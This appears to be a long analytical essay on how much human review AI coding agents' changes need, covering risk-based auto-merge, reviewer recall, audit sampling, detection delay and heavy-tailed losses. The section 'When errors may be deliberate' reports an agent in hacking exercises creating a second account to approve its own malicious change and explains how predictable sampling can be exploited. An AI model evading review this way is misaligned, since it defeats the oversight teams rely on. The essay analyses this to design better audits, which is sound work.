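Part of Meta's RADAR resembles a multi-level plan. Adams and colleagues describe "runbooks", which are standing instructions for one type of AI-written change, such as removing unused code. A runbook's changes can merge without human review only if the runbook has gone 60 days without causing an incident, with few reverts, few human rejections and enough merged changes to judge by. Runbooks with strong records can merge the half of their changes with the lowest risk scores, while others can merge only the lowest fifth. Daily caps of 10 to 2,000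 changes limit how much one runbook can merge before anyone notices a problem. Like Dodge's plan, this makes an agent earn lighter review for each type of work. But once people stop reading a runbook's changes, its record consists mostly of reverts and incidents, which include only the errors somebody noticed. A small random audit of those changes would catch some of the errors that otherwise go unnoticed.

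### Missed defects and new models

Imperfect recall increases escaped defects in two ways under a plan like CSP-1. Reviewers miss some defects in the changes they review, and each miss lengthens the run of apparently clean changes that qualifies the agent for lighter review. If the example plan's reviewers find 60% of defects and the error rate is 5%, they find defects in only 3% of the changes they review. The share reviewed then falls from 59% to 34%, and escaped defects double from 20 to 40 per 1,000 changes. To restore the original share, the team would have to raise the clearance number from 50 to 84, and about 32 defects per 1,000 changes would still escape.

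False alarms, by contrast, increase the share of changes reviewed. If reviewers wrongly object to 2% of sound changes and count each objection as a defect, even a perfect agent will have 23% of its changes reviewed instead of about 10%. The team should therefore confirm a defect before restarting the count.

To correct for missed defects, the team needs to know its reviewers' recall, the share of defects they catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known-bad outputs into the stream that people approve and measuring how many they catch. If reviewers catch six of every ten planted defects and find real ones in 3% of changes, the true error rate is about 5%. If the planted defects are easier to spot than the agent's own mistakes, the team will overestimate recall and underestimate the error rate. The team also needs a safeguard that keeps planted defects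 from merging when a reviewer misses them.

The record must show what the agent produced before anyone corrected it. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls the mistake of judging an agent by its corrected work "masking". In one of the paper's examples, the agent is right two-thirds of the time and its reviewers catch 70% of its errors. The finished work is then right 90% of the time, which makes the agent look 35% more accurate than it is. If a team relaxed review because of that 90%, reviewers would catch fewer errors and the accuracy of the finished work would fall toward two-thirds.

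After a model update, the safest course is to disregard the agent's old record and return it to full review. That is reasonable for sensitive changes, but a team whose supplier updates the model every month could rarely reduce its reviewing. Azevedo's model instead gives old evidence less weight over time. Its estimate of the agent's success rate settles at an average of the true rate and a cautious starting assumption, weighted by how fast new evidence arrives and how fast old evidence loses relevance. For an agent that is right 80% of the time, with a starting assumption of 50% and new evidence arriving five times as fast as old evidence loses relevance, the estimate settles at 75%. If the team reviewed so little that the two rates were equal, it would settle at 65%. The estimate for a good agent therefore falls gradually when people seldom check its work, which is a sensible reason to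 start checking it again.

Fading the record has the same effect whether an update changed nothing or made the agent much worse. A team could rerun a fixed set of old tasks after each update and discard the record entirely if the results drop.

### What it takes to certify an agent

To stop reviewing a class of changes altogether, a team needs good evidence that its error rate is below the break-even rate, q†. If the true rate is q, the chance that k audits in a row find nothing is (1 − q)^k, or roughly e^(−qk). This falls to 5% when qk is about 3, so after k clean audits the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/k. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Lijo uses the rule in reverse to calculate that a team needs about 3/q† clean audits to certify a rate below q†.

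At the example team's break-even rate of 0.5%, the exact number of clean audits needed is 598. At 34.5 minutes each, those audits would take 344 hours. If reviewers find only 60% of defects, the team needs 998 clean audits. Even an agent with an error rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the break-even rate, would fail the test 45% of the time, because a single defect among the 598 changes is enough to fail. The team could allow one defect, but would then need about 950 audits.

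Finding no errors in a small sample rules out only fairly high error rates. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that collects research results. An auditing agent checked the figures extracted from 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. If the auditor was right every time, this result shows only that fewer than about one paper in ten contains such an error. The researchers also checked samples of 30 papers themselves and treated the results as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

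A team can realistically collect enough clean audits to justify no longer reading its routine changes, but not its sensitive ones. For the routine changes described earlier, the break-even rate is 2.5%, and 119 clean audits would be enough. At 900 routine changes a month, that is about four days' work for the agent, though the current agent, with an error rate of 4%, would almost certainly fail. For sensitive changes, the break-even rate is 0.06%, and the team would need about 4,900 clean audits. At 100 sensitive changes a month, that would take four years, and the model would change many times before then.

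*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) offers a more flexible certificate, which covers only part of an AI system's output. In their setting, one model answers a question and another scores the answer, sending it back for revision if the score is too low. Before launch, human experts judge a sample of the answers that passed. Cho and Sun then test many release rules, each with its own minimum score and number of attempts. They apply a stricter standard than they would for a single rule, because with enough candidates a bad one would pass by luck. From the rules that pass, they choose the one that releases the most answers without human review.

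On questions about financial reports, with an error limit of 5%, the share of answers released rose from 2.5% to 24.17% as the experts judged more of them. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Releasing answers with consistently high scores either broke the 5% limit or released no more than 1.3% of answers. Even under the best rule, about three-quarters of the questions still went to people, so this kind of certificate saves a useful but limited amount of work. Updating either model would also invalidate the certificate and mean starting again.

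Whether a system passes can depend on what counts as an error. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), experts judged a customer support agent against a 5% limit on critical errors. They found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments, and the top of the confidence interval, 1.6%, was well below the limit. After launch, experts continued reviewing and found an error of some kind in 12% of 13,615 consultations. Both figures can be right because most errors aren't critical. A team that certifies its coding agent needs to decide beforehand whether a duplicated function counts as an error.

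When defects are extremely rare, sampling removes few of them. Baudin considers a supplier with three defective parts in its last million. A new delivery of 1,000 parts has a 99.6% chance of being perfect, and inspecting 260 of them without finding a fault raises that only to 99.7%. Baudin recommends building simple checks of every part into the production process and treating even one defect as a sign that something has changed. For code, this means relying on automated tests and investigating any defect that the occasional audit finds. Coding agents make errors far more often than three times in a million, but faults in some narrow types of routine change may eventually become rare enough for this approach to apply.

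### When errors may be deliberate

All these plans assume that errors don't depend on whether a change will be reviewed. But someone who wants to get a bad change past review can choose when to submit it. An AI agent may also try to evade review. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, an agent created a second account to vouch for its own malicious change. An agent trained against a fixed set of checks may also learn what those checks miss, even if it never plans to evade them.

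The 15% limit for CSP-1 is calculated for such an opponent. Hryniewicz cites a description of it as an omniscient "evil demon" that tries to outsmart the inspector. The opponent submits 50 perfect changes to reach the sampling stage, then submits only bad ones until a reviewer catches one, on average the tenth. Nine of every 60 changes, or 15%, are therefore bad and unread.

Game theorists study contests of this kind as inspection games. If the inspector follows a predictable pattern, the other side will break the rules only where nobody looks, so the inspector has to choose at random. Suppose the author of a bad change gains g if it gets through and loses L if a reviewer catches it. With a sampling fraction f and recall d, cheating doesn't pay if

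f > g/(d × (g + L))

If an agent loses nine times as much by being caught as it gains by succeeding, and reviewers catch 60% of the harmful changes they review, then reviewing 17% of changes is enough to deter it.

Hryniewicz lists three ways to sample a tenth of a stream: take every tenth item, take one at random from each group of ten, or give each item a one-in-ten chance. With the first method, an author can easily predict which changes will be reviewed. With the second, an author who sees that a reviewer has picked the third change in a group knows the next seven won't be reviewed. Only the last method leaves every change at risk of review, and only if the team makes the draw after the author has submitted the change. A team that uses a risk score also needs to check some low-scoring changes at random, since an author can make a sensitive change look routine.

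Random review deters people more than it deters coding agents. An engineer caught sabotaging code may lose their job, but an agent that keeps no memory between tasks may have nothing comparable to lose. Sampling also offers little protection against a single malicious change. If the team reviews 10% of its changes at random and catches 60% of the bad ones it reads, a malicious change has a 94% chance of getting through. Changes that could do great harm on their own, such as edits to login code or access permissions, therefore need review every time, however good the agent's record.

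## The cost of finding errors late

When a team audits a sample of merged changes, the errors it finds have already been live for days or weeks. Errors outside the sample stay live until something else reveals them. The downstream cost, c, has so far been fixed at 3,030 minutes for the example team, but in practice it depends on how long an error goes unnoticed.

### Harm per day

Let T be the detection delay in days. An escaped defect then costs

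c(T) = R + (h + u) × T

where R is the repair, h is the harm the defect does each day, and u is the work that people or agents build on it each day and will have to redo. Suppose the discount that applies twice costs the online shop 70 minutes a day in refunds and complaints. Every other day, somebody merges a change that relies on the faulty code and will take an hour to redo. Together that is 100 minutes a day. If nobody notices for 30 days, the total with a 30-minute repair is 3,030 minutes.

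On these figures c − R is 100 × T, so the break-even error rate falls as the delay grows.

| Days unnoticed | Cost of one escaped defect | Break-even error rate | Best review at an error rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 330 minutes | 5% | None |
| 10 | 1,030 minutes | 1.5% | 18 minutes |
| 30 | 3,030 minutes | 0.5% | 34.5 minutes |
| 100 | 10,030 minutes | 0.15% | 53 minutes |

A team that learns of escaped defects within three days gains nothing from human review before merging. Each halving of the delay reduces the optimal review time by about 10 minutes, as does an automated check that halves the number of defects.

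The formula assumes the work to be redone grows steadily, but it grows faster if people also build on the work that rests on the error. Anand and Singh model a chain of agents in which each step adds a new error with probability g and a check catches an inherited one with probability r. In the long run, the faulty share of the work is g/(g + r − g × r). With g at 5%, that share is about 10% if checks catch half of inherited errors, 34% if they catch a tenth, and 100% if they catch none. The model is not backed by field data, and it treats anything built on faulty work as entirely faulty, which overstates the damage in most real code.

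### Do repairs get harder with time?

Many programmers would object that R should grow too. A common rule of thumb is that an error costs many times more to fix late than early, sometimes a hundred times more. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation of this rule to a 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm and a few related works. The book's data came from large systems built in the 1970s at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. One later paper listed nine "studies" in support of the rule, but only one used real data from several projects, and four were fictitious examples.

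Menzies and colleagues then tested the rule on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time to the minute and recorded the stages at which they introduced and removed each defect. The times below cover finding, repairing and rechecking errors that programmers made while coding.

| Stage at which the team removed the error | Median time | Slowest tenth took at least |
|---|---|---|
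| Code review | 10 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Unit test | 12 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Integration test | 14 minutes | 58 minutes |
| System test | 13 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Acceptance test | 16 minutes | 60 minutes |

The median time to fix requirements errors rose more, from 13 minutes when they were caught immediately to 24 minutes when they were caught in system testing. Only one of the differences that Menzies and colleagues found between earlier and later fixes passed their statistical tests. Planning errors took three times as long to fix in unit testing as in the first review. Fix times vary so much that the tests could easily miss a rise of 60%, so late repairs may well be somewhat slower, but a hundredfold rise would have been obvious.

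The data stop before release, which is a serious limitation here. Menzies and colleagues reply that the old studies reported steep increases well before release, so these data should have shown them too. That is a good argument against the old curve, but the data still don't measure how long it takes to trace a fault in a live system that dozens of people have changed since the fault was introduced. The median project had six people and lasted only 61 days, and Boehm's own data showed a flatter curve for small projects. Every project also used one disciplined process with regular inspections, developed by the institute where two of the paper's authors worked. In support of the old curve, engineers from Toshiba and IBM have reported ratios of 137 to 1 and 117 to 1 between fixes after delivery and early fixes on large projects, but they didn't publish the data.

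For the example team, an escaped defect takes 1.6 times as long to repair, which adds 18 minutes. If the extra time were the only harm from finding it late, the break-even error rate would be 83%, and review would be justified for hardly any agent. The case for review therefore depends on the harm a defect does while it is live. A team that estimates c by multiplying its repair time by a hundred may get a reasonable number only by luck.

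### How long a sample takes to find a new fault

Suppose that after a model update, an agent starts to mishandle time zones in a share p of its changes. The team audits a fraction f of changes at random, and an audit finds the fault with probability d if it is there. Each new change then has a chance of f × d × p of revealing the problem, so the first catch comes on average after

1/(f × d × p) changes

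Of those changes, a share p is bad. The number of bad changes that have entered the code by then is therefore about

1/(f × d)

whatever p is. If the team audits 10% of changes, recall is 50% and the fault affects 1% of changes, the first catch comes after 2,000 changes, or two months for the example team, and 20 of them are bad. A fault ten times as common would come to light in six days, again after about 20 bad changes.

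These are averages, and the actual search time varies widely by chance. The search has a 37% chance of taking more than two months and a 5% chance of taking more than six. Auditing only on Fridays adds a few days, which is little compared with two months but would matter to a team that audits most of its changes.

Rarer faults do more harm before they are found, because the average number of bad changes is the same but each stays live for longer. With n changes a month, and if only an audit can reveal the fault, the total time that bad changes spend live averages 1/((f × d)² × p × n) months. In the example this is 40 months, or 20 bad changes for two months each. If each bad change causes 100 minutes of harm a day, the total is about 2,000 hours. If the fault affects only 0.5% of changes, the harm doubles. Auditing 20% of changes instead of 10% cuts the harm to a quarter, because half as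 many bad changes stay live for half as long.

Unlike Deming's all-or-none rule, this gives a team a reason to audit part of its output. Suppose a new kind of fault appears every six months and each audit takes about 10 minutes, enough to find half the defects at the usual search time. The team loses about 350 hours a month to audits and harm if it audits a tenth of changes, 177 if it audits all of them, and 88 if it audits the best fraction, about a third. The best fraction is proportional to the cube root of the daily harm, so it halves for a fault that does an eighth as much daily harm.

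The calculation assumes that finding one instance of an error lets the team find all the others. That is plausible for an error with a recognisable pattern that an agent can search for, such as a misused time-zone function, but less plausible for an error of judgement that looks different each time.

### Noticing a rise in the error rate

An update can also make an agent worse overall without adding a new kind of fault. A single defect is then weak evidence, since auditors find some every month anyway, so the team needs a rule for when the number of defects is too high to be due to chance.

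The oldest such rule is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart invented for telephone factories in the 1920s. The team works out how much the count normally varies and investigates when it goes beyond a limit, traditionally three standard deviations from the average. Suppose the example team audits 100 changes a month and finds half the defects in them. At an error rate of 5%, it finds an average of 2.5 defects a month, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The limit is 7.2, so the team investigates if it finds eight or more defects in a month.

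A control chart treats each month separately. Two months with six defects each would together be strong evidence of a problem, but neither would raise an alarm alone. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, carries evidence forward. The team keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero, subtracts 1 point for every audit, adds 20 for every defect found, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a set level. Without the floor at zero, a good year could push the total so low that a sudden decline in quality would go unnoticed for months.

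Suppose an update triples the error rate to 15%, so auditors find 7.5 defects a month. These are the averages for several versions of the two rules.

| Rule | Time between false alarms | Time to notice the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly chart, alarm at 8 defects | 270 months | 2.1 months |
| Monthly chart, alarm at 7 defects | 77 months | 1.6 months |
| Running total, alarm at 80 points | 86 months | 1.3 months |
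| Running total, alarm at 60 points | 22 months | 0.9 months |
| Running total, alarm at 40 points | 6 months | 0.6 months |

The running total detects a rise a little sooner than the chart does, with about the same number of false alarms. Its advantage is greater for smaller rises, which a monthly count rarely shows.

The example team should choose a low alarm level. Lowering it from 60 points to 40 would reveal a bad update about 35 audits sooner. In that time the agent would submit 350 changes, with about 35 more defects than before the update. At 3,030 minutes each, those defects would take up nearly 1,800 hours. The lower level would also cause between one and two more false alarms a year. If the team expects one bad update a year, the lower level would be worthwhile even if each false alarm led to a month of reviewing everything, which takes 576 hours.

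Better audits shorten the delay without this trade-off. In Anand and Singh's simulation, a controller checks for signs that a testing tool has broken. When a broken tool gave a warning sign 30% of the time, the controller took an average of 5.1 steps to detect the fault. When it gave one 99% of the time, the average fell to 1.0 steps. A healthy tool gave misleading signs at the same rate in both cases.

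### Before or after the merge

Reviewing a change takes the same time before or after the merge, so the choice depends on whether the delay or the exposure of users to defects costs more. If the review happens equally soon in both cases, reviewing before the merge is better when

q × d × (h + u) > w

where w is the cost of holding one change for a day.

If the team loses one minute for every 100 minutes a change waits, as guessed earlier, it loses 4.8 minutes when a change waits an eight-hour day. If review finds 90% of defects, the team loses 0.05 × 0.9 × 100, or 4.5 minutes, by merging the average change a day before its review. So for the average change, it hardly matters whether review comes before or after merging.

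The timing of review matters much more once the team separates routine changes from sensitive ones, as in the example with 900 routine changes and 100 sensitive ones. If the harm from each defect is spread over 30 days, a routine defect does 20 minutes of harm a day and a sensitive one does 820. Each day of exposure then adds, on average, about 0.7 minutes of harm per routine change and 103 per sensitive change. The team should merge routine changes and audit them later, but hold every sensitive change until somebody has read it.

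A longer queue doesn't change this result if it delays reviews and audits equally, but it may delay audits more. An author whose change is stuck will remind the reviewer, whereas nobody is waiting for an audit, so a busy team probably postpones audits first. Firms have seen approval times rise by more than half after adopting agents, which makes it tempting to merge changes before reviewing them, but no study seems to have compared merging before review with merging after it within the same teams. A firm could do so by randomly choosing which routine changes to merge before review.

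Fast rollback, the ability to restore the previous version quickly, strengthens the case for later review because it shortens exposure to errors. It helps most when a fault is noticed quickly. If checkout fails and monitoring raises an alarm after five minutes, a ten-minute rollback limits the outage to fifteen minutes, while a five-hour repair would extend it to just over five hours. If a discount has been wrong for a month, rolling back in ten minutes rather than five hours makes almost no difference. A team with good monitoring and fast rollback can therefore safely merge changes whose failures would be obvious and review them later, but it still needs audits to find errors that monitoring would miss.

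### When a change is too old to roll back

Rollback also becomes less useful as a change gets older. In July 2026, Microsoft updated the gateway servers that connect users to Microsoft 365, its email and office service. The update contained a bug that could freeze a server under heavy load. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update had passed load testing and ran worldwide without trouble for more than three months. The tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, but the bug was worse on newer machines with more cores.

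On 12 November, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026). The preliminary report had attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14%, to an unrelated fault. Microsoft says the system would normally have coped with all three events, but servers froze and their traffic moved to healthy ones, which then froze too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, based on the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

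Microsoft had the usual tools for undoing a bad change, including rollback, "flighting" (releasing a change to a few users first) and feature flags (which turn new code off without a new release). Constantin reports that, according to an executive, none of them could quickly reverse a bug that was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update to restore the old behaviour.

*AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that Microsoft said AI agents played no part in the outage. The case is therefore evidence about late discovery in general, though agents' changes could hide similar bugs. An audit in August might not have helped, because a reviewer would have found little in the code to show that the tests had used the wrong machines. A load test on newer machines would have been more likely to help.

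The bug did no visible harm for over three months and then a great deal in one day, but the formula's steady daily harm still works as an average. If a hidden fault has a 1% chance each day of meeting the conditions that trigger it, and the failure would then do 10,000 minutes of harm, the expected harm is about 100 minutes a day until someone finds it. The formula leaves out the growing difficulty of reversing the change. A sensible deadline for audits is therefore the point at which the team could no longer undo the change with its ordinary tools. For many teams that may be only days away, for instance if a later change alters the format of the stored data so that the old version of the code can't read it.

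Some harm is irreversible from the start. A faulty billing change may send every customer the wrong invoice within minutes of its release. If such a mistake does 3,000 minutes of harm at once and none afterwards, an audit the next day does not reduce the harm from that change, though it may prevent a repeat. At an error rate of 5% and a recall of 90%, review before merging prevents an average of 135 minutes of harm per change. This equals the benefit of avoiding 28 days of waiting, so no ordinary review queue would be long enough to justify merging first.

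Actions that an agent takes directly can leave even less time to catch a mistake. Woodruff notes that the deletion of the PocketOS database took nine seconds. Human review of such a command is useful only before it runs, unless the system delays the effect. Railway limits losses this way by letting users undo deletions for 48 hours, so finding the mistake within that window still helps.

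## How rare, very large losses change the answer

The calculations so far use the average loss per escaped defect, which is 3,030 minutes for the example team. An average works well when a team sees enough defects for small and large losses to balance out. But when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare events make up most of the total, a team may go for years without seeing one of those events, so its average can't be relied on.

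### When the average never settles

The usual model for such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss L is larger than x is

P(L > x) = (x_m/x)^α

Here x_m is the smallest possible loss, and the tail exponent α describes how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. A loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely at α = 2, but only 5.5 times less likely at α = 0.74.

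The average loss is α × x_m/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite if α is 1 or less. At α = 0.74, losses in each tenfold range of sizes are ten times as large as those in the range below but only 5.5 times rarer, so each range adds 1.8 times as much to the average as the one below it, and the sum grows without limit.

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) argues that models with an infinite average loss fit many kinds of loss better than models with a finite average, even though no company can lose more money than the world contains. A modeller can set an upper bound on losses, but the answer then depends on which bound they choose.

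Suppose the losses from the example team's escaped defects follow a Pareto distribution with α = 0.8, a minimum of one hour and a maximum of a million hours. Half of these defects lose the team less than 2.4 hours each, but the average loss is about 75 hours. If five defects escape each month, the team records 60 losses a year, which average about 12 hours in a typical year. If the team used that recorded average in the formula, it would review each change for about 13 minutes, but the true average justifies 41 minutes. Lijo's formula for misjudging the agent also applies to misjudged losses, and by that formula this mistake loses the team more than 50 minutes per change.

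Engineers who run online services have a similar problem with the average time they take to resolve an incident. Surfing Complexity's blog post *MTTR* (2024) suggests checking whether most of an organisation's downtime comes from many short incidents or a few long ones. Its author believes that if a few long ones dominate, trends in the average convey no useful information. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations at Google and also found such averages poorly suited to decisions about incidents.

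### Measured tails

Nobody seems to have measured α for coding agents' errors, so the nearest evidence comes from data breaches, other cyber losses and power cuts. Some researchers report the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1, so a reported exponent of 1.5 implies a finite average loss if it is α but an infinite one if it is α + 1. The table below converts such figures to α.

The data on breaches are the most extensive. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied the number of personal identities lost per breach. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, analysed 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each. Breaches that large were less than a tenth of all breaches but accounted for over 99% of the lost records.

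*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify more than 150 events that hit several organisations at once, with the number of victims as a stand-in for the loss. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier studies of power cuts, which measured the size of the cuts by energy, power or customers affected. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analysed cyber-crime complaints, most of them about fraud.

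| Kind of loss | Tail exponent α | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Identities lost per data breach | 0.7 | Maillart and Sornette |
| Records lost per large data breach | 0.57 in 2007, falling to 0.37 in 2015 | Wheatley and colleagues |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Victims per multi-victim cyber event | 0.74 | Henderson and colleagues |
| Banks' operational losses, by line of business | 0.7 to 1.2 | Chen and Wang |
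| Power cuts | 0.3 to 1.0 | Hartmann and colleagues |
| Cyber-crime complaints | 1.24 | *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* |

Most of these exponents are below 1, which would make the average infinite, but the data are rarely sufficient to prove that it is. Henderson and colleagues could not rule out a lognormal distribution, in which very large losses are rarer and the average is finite. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) fitted a lognormal distribution and a Pareto distribution with a maximum size to hacking breaches, and found the two fits statistically indistinguishable. Extrapolating beyond the data is even riskier. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times larger than the largest in their data would occur about once in 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years.

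There are good reasons to doubt that one team's agents would produce the same exponents. Many breaches involve attackers who look for the most valuable data, whereas an agent's bugs are not targeted this way. A lost record is also a different unit from a minute of work. The data sets also mix organisations of all sizes, whereas a single online shop can lose only the customer records it has. Maillart and Sornette attribute the low exponent in their data to the combination of a few enormous organisations and a largest possible loss that grows faster than an organisation's size.

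The comparison is still useful, because ordinary software errors can also do vast damage. One of the largest events in Henderson and colleagues' data was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. The *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a year of reports from Microsoft and Google, configuration errors caused most of the cloud failures that affected several regions. Agents now edit configuration files, and a one-line change to one can affect every server.

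*Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016) examined 60,767 security incidents at one large organisation and measured the effort staff spent resolving each one, which is closer to minutes of work. A few incidents took orders of magnitude more effort than most, but the distribution became less skewed over six years. This suggests that a company can reduce its largest losses, and that a team shouldn't treat its tail exponent as fixed.

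### A loss of a million hours

Suppose each of the example team's changes also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing an error that would lose 60 million minutes of work. That is a million hours, about as much as 500 people work in a year, and losing it would put many companies out of business. Both figures are invented, but a team that stores payment details for thousands of customers could not easily dismiss them.

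If nothing stops such errors, they add 600 minutes to the expected loss per change, four times the 150 minutes from routine defects. Yet the team is unlikely to notice the danger from experience. At 12,000 changes a year, the loss would happen about once every eight years, and the team has a 55% chance of avoiding it in any five-year period.

A clean record of that length proves little. By the rule of three, the team would need about 300,000 changes without such a loss to be 95% confident that the chance of one is below 1 in 100,000 per change. Making that many changes would take 25 years, and the team would replace its agents many times in that period.

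Aircraft and nuclear engineers met this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run without failure for a time t₀. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is then

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After any period without a failure, there is therefore only a 50% chance of getting through another period of the same length without one. If the example team has gone five years, or 60,000 changes, without the disaster, this formula gives a 1.6% chance that it will happen in the next 1,000 changes, which is about a month of work. The expected loss for that month is about 16,000 hours, or about 19 times the 851 hours spent on review and routine defects.

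Strong prior beliefs can justify more confidence, but then the confidence comes mostly from those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a program should run for a million hours before failing, but the tester can watch it for only a thousand, so the tester has to believe in the million hours almost from the start. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running time.

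*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) calculates how long it would take to test a system that should fail on only one ten-hour mission in a billion. Seeing one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Pooling many teams' experience is not a reliable way to estimate the risk of a very large loss, even though agents open 300,000 pull requests on GitHub in about two hours. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same software can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are. If an agent had no access to live data at a thousand other companies, its record there is no evidence of what it would do with access at this one. Nor does anyone systematically record which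 of the agents' pull requests on GitHub ended in disaster.

Simulation is more promising. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) returns to the subject and notes that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test environment is realistic and whether the test detects failures. A team could have its agents make 300,000 changes to a copy of its system, but the result would only cover the kinds of disaster that the copy can suffer. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can prove, when the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that can be collected about it.

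### Longer reviews or smaller losses

How the team should respond to the million-hour loss depends on whether reviewers can see it coming. If they find these errors as readily as routine defects, the amount at stake in each change rises from 150 minutes to 750. The best review time becomes

V* = 15 × ln(750/15) ≈ 59 minutes

instead of 34.5. A fivefold increase in the stakes lengthens the review by only 24 minutes because of the logarithm. Those 24 minutes are well spent, though, and save about 600 hours a month.

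If reviewers can find at most half of these errors, at least 300 minutes of expected loss per change remain however long they review. A loss limit, such as narrower permissions, separate backups or a staged release (to a few users first), can reduce that remainder. If it cuts the worst loss to a tenth, or 100,000 hours, it removes 540 of the 600 minutes without any review. The table compares the best policies with and without such a limit, leaving out any time or money the limit itself requires.

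| Share of the rare errors that reviewers can find | Best review, no limit | Total hours a month | Best review, tenfold limit | Total hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59 minutes | 1,253 | 40 minutes | 935 |
| Half | 51 minutes | 6,125 | 37 minutes | 1,396 |
| None | 34.5 minutes | 10,851 | 34.5 minutes | 1,851 |

If reviewers can find all of these errors, the loss limit saves 318 hours a month, which is useful but may not be worth much rebuilding. If they can find only half, it saves about 4,700 hours, the working time of about 28 engineers. No change in review time saves nearly as much. When reviewers can't find half the errors, reviewing for 34.5 minutes instead of 51 adds only about 225 hours to the total.

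The lower rows are probably more accurate for most teams. Some disastrous errors are obvious in a diff, such as a command that deletes a table of customer records, but others depend on facts outside the code, such as which database a stored password opens or how a server behaves under heavy load. Reviewers in the experiments missed about half of much simpler defects, and the best-known database incidents bypassed code review.

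If the team can tell which changes are dangerous, it can also use review more efficiently. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 monthly changes could cause the million-hour loss, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, and reviewers can find all such errors. The best policy is to spend about 90 minutes reviewing each of those changes and 34.5 minutes on each of the others. The total is about 944 hours, nearly as low as with a tenfold loss limit and uniform reviews. This works only if the team never mistakes a dangerous change for a routine one.

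### What a cap does to a heavy tail

Real losses come in every size, so a loss limit affects many possible events at once. If losses follow a Pareto distribution and a limit stops any of them from exceeding M, the average becomes

x_m × (1 + ((M/x_m)^(1 − α) − 1)/(1 − α))

The table gives this average in hours for a minimum loss of one hour.

| Largest possible loss | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 | α = 1.24 |
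|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 38 | 16 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 hours | 98 | 28 | 4.7 |
| 100,000 hours | 249 | 46 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 626 | 75 | 5.0 |
| No limit | Infinite | Infinite | 5.2 |

At α = 0.8, lowering the cap from a million hours to a thousand cuts the average loss from about 75 hours to 16, although it affects only one defect in 250. At α = 1.24, the exponent of the cyber-crime complaints, the same change has little effect on the average. A team that doesn't know its exponent can't calculate how much a loss limit would save, but the limit makes the exponent matter much less. The average for α = 0.6 is about 125 times the average for α = 1.24 with a cap of a million hours, but only about nine times with a cap of a thousand.

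A loss limit also makes a clean record more informative. At a search time of 15 minutes, reviewing for a 60-million-minute loss stops being worthwhile only when the chance of that loss falls below 1 in 4 million per change. Showing from experience that the chance is that low would take 12 million clean changes, or 1,000 years. If a limit holds the loss to 60,000 minutes (1,000 hours), the chance only has to be below 1 in 4,000, and one year of clean changes is enough to show that.

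Backup plans illustrate how such limits affect rare, very large losses. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) models a company whose cloud provider fails. The company loses a fixed amount each day until its backup plan starts, a smaller amount each day until the service returns, and progressively less as the company recovers. If the plan starts after one day and prevents 80% of further losses, a ten-day outage with two days of recovery costs the equivalent of three full days instead of eleven. If the outage ends within half a day, the plan never starts and saves nothing. A company that judged its backup plan by typical, short outages would therefore think it useless.

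Cloud services seem to have improved most at recovering from their longest failures. Talluri and colleagues compared recent failures with older records and found that the median recovery time had not improved in 20 years, but the 95th-percentile failure duration was four to ten times shorter. The older records cover different kinds of system, so the comparison is rough.

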